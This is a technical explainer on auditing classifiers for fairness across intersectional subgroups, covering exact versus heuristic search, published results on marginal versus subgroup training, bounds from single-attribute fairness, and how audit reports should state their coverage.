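Planted groups test the heuristic in general, but an auditor can also use brute force to test it on the classifier under audit. Kearns and colleagues did a check of this kind on a single pair of attributes. A fuller test would divide the heuristic's score by the exact worst score for each of the 153 pairs, and then for a few of the 816 sets of three. It would cover only a few sets of three because, with a free cut-off as in the regression's rule, each has up to about 900 million distinct threshold groups on the 1,396 low-crime communities, compared with about 2 million for a pair. If the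 heuristic finds 95% of the worst score for pairs but only 70% for sets of three, it will probably do worse still on all 18 attributes together. In that case, the auditor should use a solver, or run several heuristics and report the highest score.

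## What an audit of few attributes misses, and how to report it

The audit of the communities data covered only two of the 18 protected attributes. How much this matters depends on how often a classifier is fair to the groups an auditor checks but unfair to others. Researchers have measured this by training classifiers to be fair on one attribute at a time, then auditing them on a larger class of groups.

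### Training on single attributes, then auditing a larger class

Kearns and colleagues ran this comparison on four datasets in 2018. They trained some classifiers to equalize false positive rates on each attribute separately (marginal training) and used their own method to train others to equalize the rates across linear threshold subgroups (subgroup training). They then measured the remaining subgroup unfairness in both sets with their regression-based auditor.

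| Dataset | Cases | Protected attributes | Subgroup unfairness after marginal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Falls, but much less than with subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Falls nearly as much as with subgroup training |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Falls, but much less than with subgroup training |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Shows no steady relation to marginal unfairness |

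Subgroup training on Communities and Crime cut the worst score from 0.026 to under 0.005 but added four points of error. For a group whose low-crime members make up 10% of all communities, those scores correspond to gaps of 26 percentage points and under 5. Marginal training fell further behind subgroup training as the researchers demanded more fairness.

Checking protected attributes one at a time can be unsafe even when there are few of them. The Adult data has only three (age, race and gender), and marginal training left much more subgroup unfairness there than subgroup training did. Marginal training was almost enough on the Law School data, which has four (race, income, age and gender).

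The Student result looks the worst for marginal training but is the weakest evidence against it. Subgroup training reduced the score to zero, while marginal training never got it below 0.002. In a dataset of 396 students, a score of 0.002 amounts to less than one extra false positive.

The comparison also favors subgroup training because the same auditor guided that training and measured the results, both on the training data. Some of the remaining unfairness may come from single attributes rather than combinations. Marginal training split each numeric attribute only at its mean, but a threshold rule can split it anywhere, so the auditor could find a gap at the extremes of a single attribute.

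### Results with two to 18 attributes

Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with a new training method called doubly regressing. For every group on a list, the method records +1 if a person belongs to it and −1 if not. A second model, the adversary, adjusts a weighted sum of these entries and a function of the classifier's scores to make the two match as closely as possible. If the scores contain no information about group membership, no adjustment produces a good match. The classifier learns to predict accurately while keeping the match poor. One adversary covers the whole list, so going from 16 fully specified cells to 16,384 added only 27% to the running time.

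The new method had little advantage with few attributes. On the Adult data with four yes-or-no attributes, and on Dutch census data with two, it did about as well as a penalty on single-attribute gaps and a re-implementation of GerryFair. On online comments grouped by sex, race and religion, the single-attribute penalty did worse on combinations. On the communities data with 18 attributes, the new method beat that penalty on both single attributes and combinations, and beat GerryFair on single attributes.

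The two studies therefore reached different conclusions about Adult, but they measured different things. The 2018 study compared false positive rates across linear threshold subgroups in a sample of about 2,000 people. The 2025 study compared positive classification rates across 16 cells, using 48,842 people. Whether marginal training is enough depends on the measure, the group class and the data.

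The result for 18 attributes covers less than it seems to, because the score gives little weight to small cells. Of the 1,180 occupied cells in the communities data, 1,175 each contain at most 1% of the communities. The score multiplies a cell's gap by its size, so none of these cells can score above 0.01, and only the other five can score higher. Kim and colleagues found that their method reliably reduced gaps on new data in large cells but not in small ones.

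### When results for single attributes limit the rest

In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau work out when an auditor can infer the worst combination from single attributes. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, and take the largest value over all pairs of groups and both decisions. Their result needs two conditions. The attributes must be independent of one another in the population, so that knowing someone's sex tells you nothing about their race. They must also be independent among the people who receive each decision. Then:

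worst log-ratio between combinations ≤ sum of the worst log-ratios for each attribute

For a yes-or-no decision, both conditions can hold only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. A version that considers only acceptances is more useful because it requires independence in the population and among accepted people, but not among rejected people. In that version, the two sides are equal.

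Suppose a lender accepts 40% of applicants, and the four combinations of race and sex are the same size. It accepts 48% of men and 32% of women, and 48% of white and 32% of black applicants, so each ratio is 1.5. If the conditions hold, the lender accepts 57.6% of white men and 25.6% of black women, a ratio of 2.25, or 1.5 × 1.5. Even when the rates for single attributes limit the gaps between combinations, the worst-off combination can fare much worse than any group defined by one attribute.

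Independence in the population alone is not enough. Suppose the lender instead accepts 75% of black men and of white women, but 25% of white men and of black women. Race and sex are still independent among applicants, and the acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex. An auditor using only the single-attribute results would predict a ratio of 1 between combinations, but the true ratio is 3. The second condition fails because black men and white women make up three quarters of the people accepted.

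Molina and Loiseau also prove a bound that holds without independence:

ε = sum of the worst log-ratios for each attribute + 2√2 × s / √δ

Here *s* measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions, and is zero when they meet both. The guarantee allows exceptions, in that if someone draws a decision at random and then draws two people who received it, the log-ratio between their groups exceeds ε with probability at most δ. In the example with a true ratio of 3, *s* is about 0.48. With δ = 0.1, the bound allows a ratio of about 70, which is too loose to be useful. The paper calls its bounds "not very effective".

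The simple sum did better as an estimate. In US census data from 1990, it came reasonably close to the true figure on average across 12 sets of eight attributes. But in randomly generated data with ten attributes, it was close to zero whatever the true figure. An auditor can use the sum to decide which systems need a closer look, but not to conclude that a system is fair.

The paper also describes a way to improve the estimate by merging attributes, for example by treating race and sex as one attribute with four values. At each step, an algorithm chooses the merger that leaves *s* smallest, provided every resulting group has enough data. An auditor who can't check every combination could use this to decide which attributes to examine together.

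### A limit that covers unlisted attributes

An audit can also miss unfairness that depends on an attribute the auditor did not list. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) gives an example in which the auditor lists color and height but not whether a person wears a hat. The classifier has an average error of 50% for every combination of color and height, but it is wrong about everyone with a hat.

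An auditor can put an upper limit on the unfairness to any possible group, including groups defined by unlisted attributes, without listing the groups. The auditor sorts the cases by how badly the classifier did on each. The worst group is always either everyone above some point in this order or everyone below it. For false positives, the worst group is everyone the classifier wrongly flagged.

In the earlier invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 140 of the 1,396 low-crime communities, out of 1,994 communities in all. Treated as one group, those 140 make up 7% of all communities and have a false positive rate 90 points above the overall rate, so they score 0.063. If an audit's worst group scored 0.028, no group outside the audit could score more than 0.063 in the same data. This limit is very easy to compute, but it is usually much higher than the score of any group an auditor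 would care about.

The limit depends on weighting groups by size. Khani and colleagues prove that if every group counts equally, no finite sample is enough to reliably estimate the worst gap, because a tiny group might not appear in the sample.

### "None exists", "none found" and "not checked"

The auditor's wording should make clear how much the audit covered. Three statements that readers easily confuse need different evidence.

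| Statement | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "No group in this class exceeds the limit" | A score for every group, or a proven upper bound below the limit | Groups outside the class |
| "Our search found no group above the limit" | The search method and the highest score it found | Groups outside the class, and groups in it that the search missed |
| "We did not check these groups" | A description of the groups | Whether the classifier treats them fairly |

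An auditor who uses a heuristic can state only that the search found no group over the limit, because a heuristic can miss worse groups, as GerryFair did when Němeček and colleagues tested it. If a solver stops early, what the auditor can state depends on the limit. In the earlier example, the worst score was between 0.030 and 0.034, so the auditor can state that no group exceeds a limit of 0.035, but only that the search found none over a limit of 0.032.

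All three statements are about scores in the data. If the auditor wants to generalize to a wider population, some groups will be too small to support a conclusion either way. The auditor should list these groups as unresolved, with the details that *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends.

### What the report must state

Two auditors with the same data and the same classifier can reach opposite conclusions because they made different choices. Readers can judge the result only if the report states these choices:

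- the protected attributes the auditor checked, and those in the data that the auditor left out
- the cut-points or bands for each numeric attribute
- the highest number of attributes that any group combines, and whether the audit also covers groups with fewer
- the minimum group size, and how many groups it excluded
- the search method, with the upper bound and any proof of optimality if the auditor used a solver
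- the measure, the limit, and the size and rate of the worst group
- the source of the data, including whether the developer trained the classifier on it
- the confidence level, and any correction for testing many groups.

The choice of cut-point alone can reverse a finding. Suppose a tool flags 40% of people under 25, who are an eighth of the population, and 20% of everyone else, for an overall rate of 22.5%. If the audit splits ages at 25, the younger group scores 0.022 and fails a limit of 0.02, but if it splits them at 40, the younger group is half the population, has a rate of 25%, and passes with a score of 0.0125.

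Leaving out the simpler groups can also hide a problem, as in the earlier example where black men and black women each pass but black people as a whole fail.

The audit report should give group sizes and rates because the weighted score can stay the same while treatment gets much worse. Molina and Loiseau describe a population in which one group makes up 1% and 990 others make up 0.1% each. At first, a classifier accepts everyone in the largest group and half of each small group. Later it accepts everyone in half of the small groups and nobody in the rest. For 99% of the population, the gap between their group's acceptance rate and the overall rate grows from half a percentage point to about 50 points, but the worst weighted score across all groups is 0.00495 both times.

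Correcting for multiple tests also affects which gaps an audit reports. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses uncorrected confidence intervals for its main score but corrected tests to count violations, so a gap can add to the score without being counted as a violation.

### A sample statement

Suppose an auditor has used the exact two-attribute method on the communities data, with an invented classifier and a limit of 0.01. The finding could read:

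> We audited the false positive rates of a classifier that predicts which of 1,994 US communities have a high rate of violent crime. The data contain 18 protected attributes. We checked two, the percentages of white and of black residents, which we chose before seeing any predictions. We scored every group that a weighted sum of these two percentages can define with the cut-off at the average community, and set no minimum group size. None of these groups scored above our limit of 0.01. The highest score was 0.004, for a group containing 400 low-crime communities, of which the classifier wrongly flagged 12%, compared with 10% overall. We did not check other cut-offs or any group defined using the other 16 attributes, which include the percentage of Hispanic residents and average income by race. Groups that we did not check could score up to 0.063. Our results describe these communities in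 the data used to train the classifier, and do not show how it would perform on other communities or in later years, or how it affects individual residents.

The shorter finding "the classifier is fair by race" would be wrong because the audit left out Hispanic and Asian residents. If the auditor had scored only the 400 groups on the grid, the auditor would have to write "400 groups on a grid of weights" instead of "every group". If the auditor had run GerryFair's regression on all 18 attributes, the finding would be "our search found no group above 0.01, but it can miss groups".

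### The case for a narrow, complete audit

Anyone with the data can check a clean result from a complete audit. Once a regulator has fixed the group class and the data, two competent auditors must get the same worst score. Broad heuristic searches can produce different scores, and a weaker search finds fewer problems, so a company that pays for its own audit has a reason to choose a weak one.

A narrow audit also makes better use of limited data because its groups are usually fewer and larger. The groups are easier to describe, and the audit is cheap enough to repeat whenever the developer updates the system. A fixed list of groups, such as the one in Local Law 144, lets outsiders compare companies.

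### The case for a broad, uncertain audit

An audit is meant to find people whom a system treats badly, and an auditor can find them without a complete search. A heuristic search can miss harm, but that matters only when it finds nothing. An audit of few attributes, by contrast, will always miss harm that appears only in the attributes it leaves out, and readers may take a clean result to mean that the system treats everyone well.

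Developers also tend to fix what auditors measure. Kim and colleagues found that when their method did not enforce fairness for single-attribute groups, fairness on single attributes could get worse even though combinations of attributes were treated fairly. A company that knows an auditor will check only race and sex has little reason to correct errors that affect disabled people. Němeček and colleagues accept that some groups are too small to evaluate reliably, but still see merit in evaluating every group an auditor can.

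A narrow audit is better for deciding whether a system passes a legal standard, and a broad one is better for finding faults to fix. An auditor can do both if the report keeps their findings separate. With yes-or-no attributes, auditors often don't need to choose, because a computer can quickly score every group defined by up to three of 18 attributes. The choice is harder when groups are defined by weighted sums of numeric attributes, because there are far more such groups.
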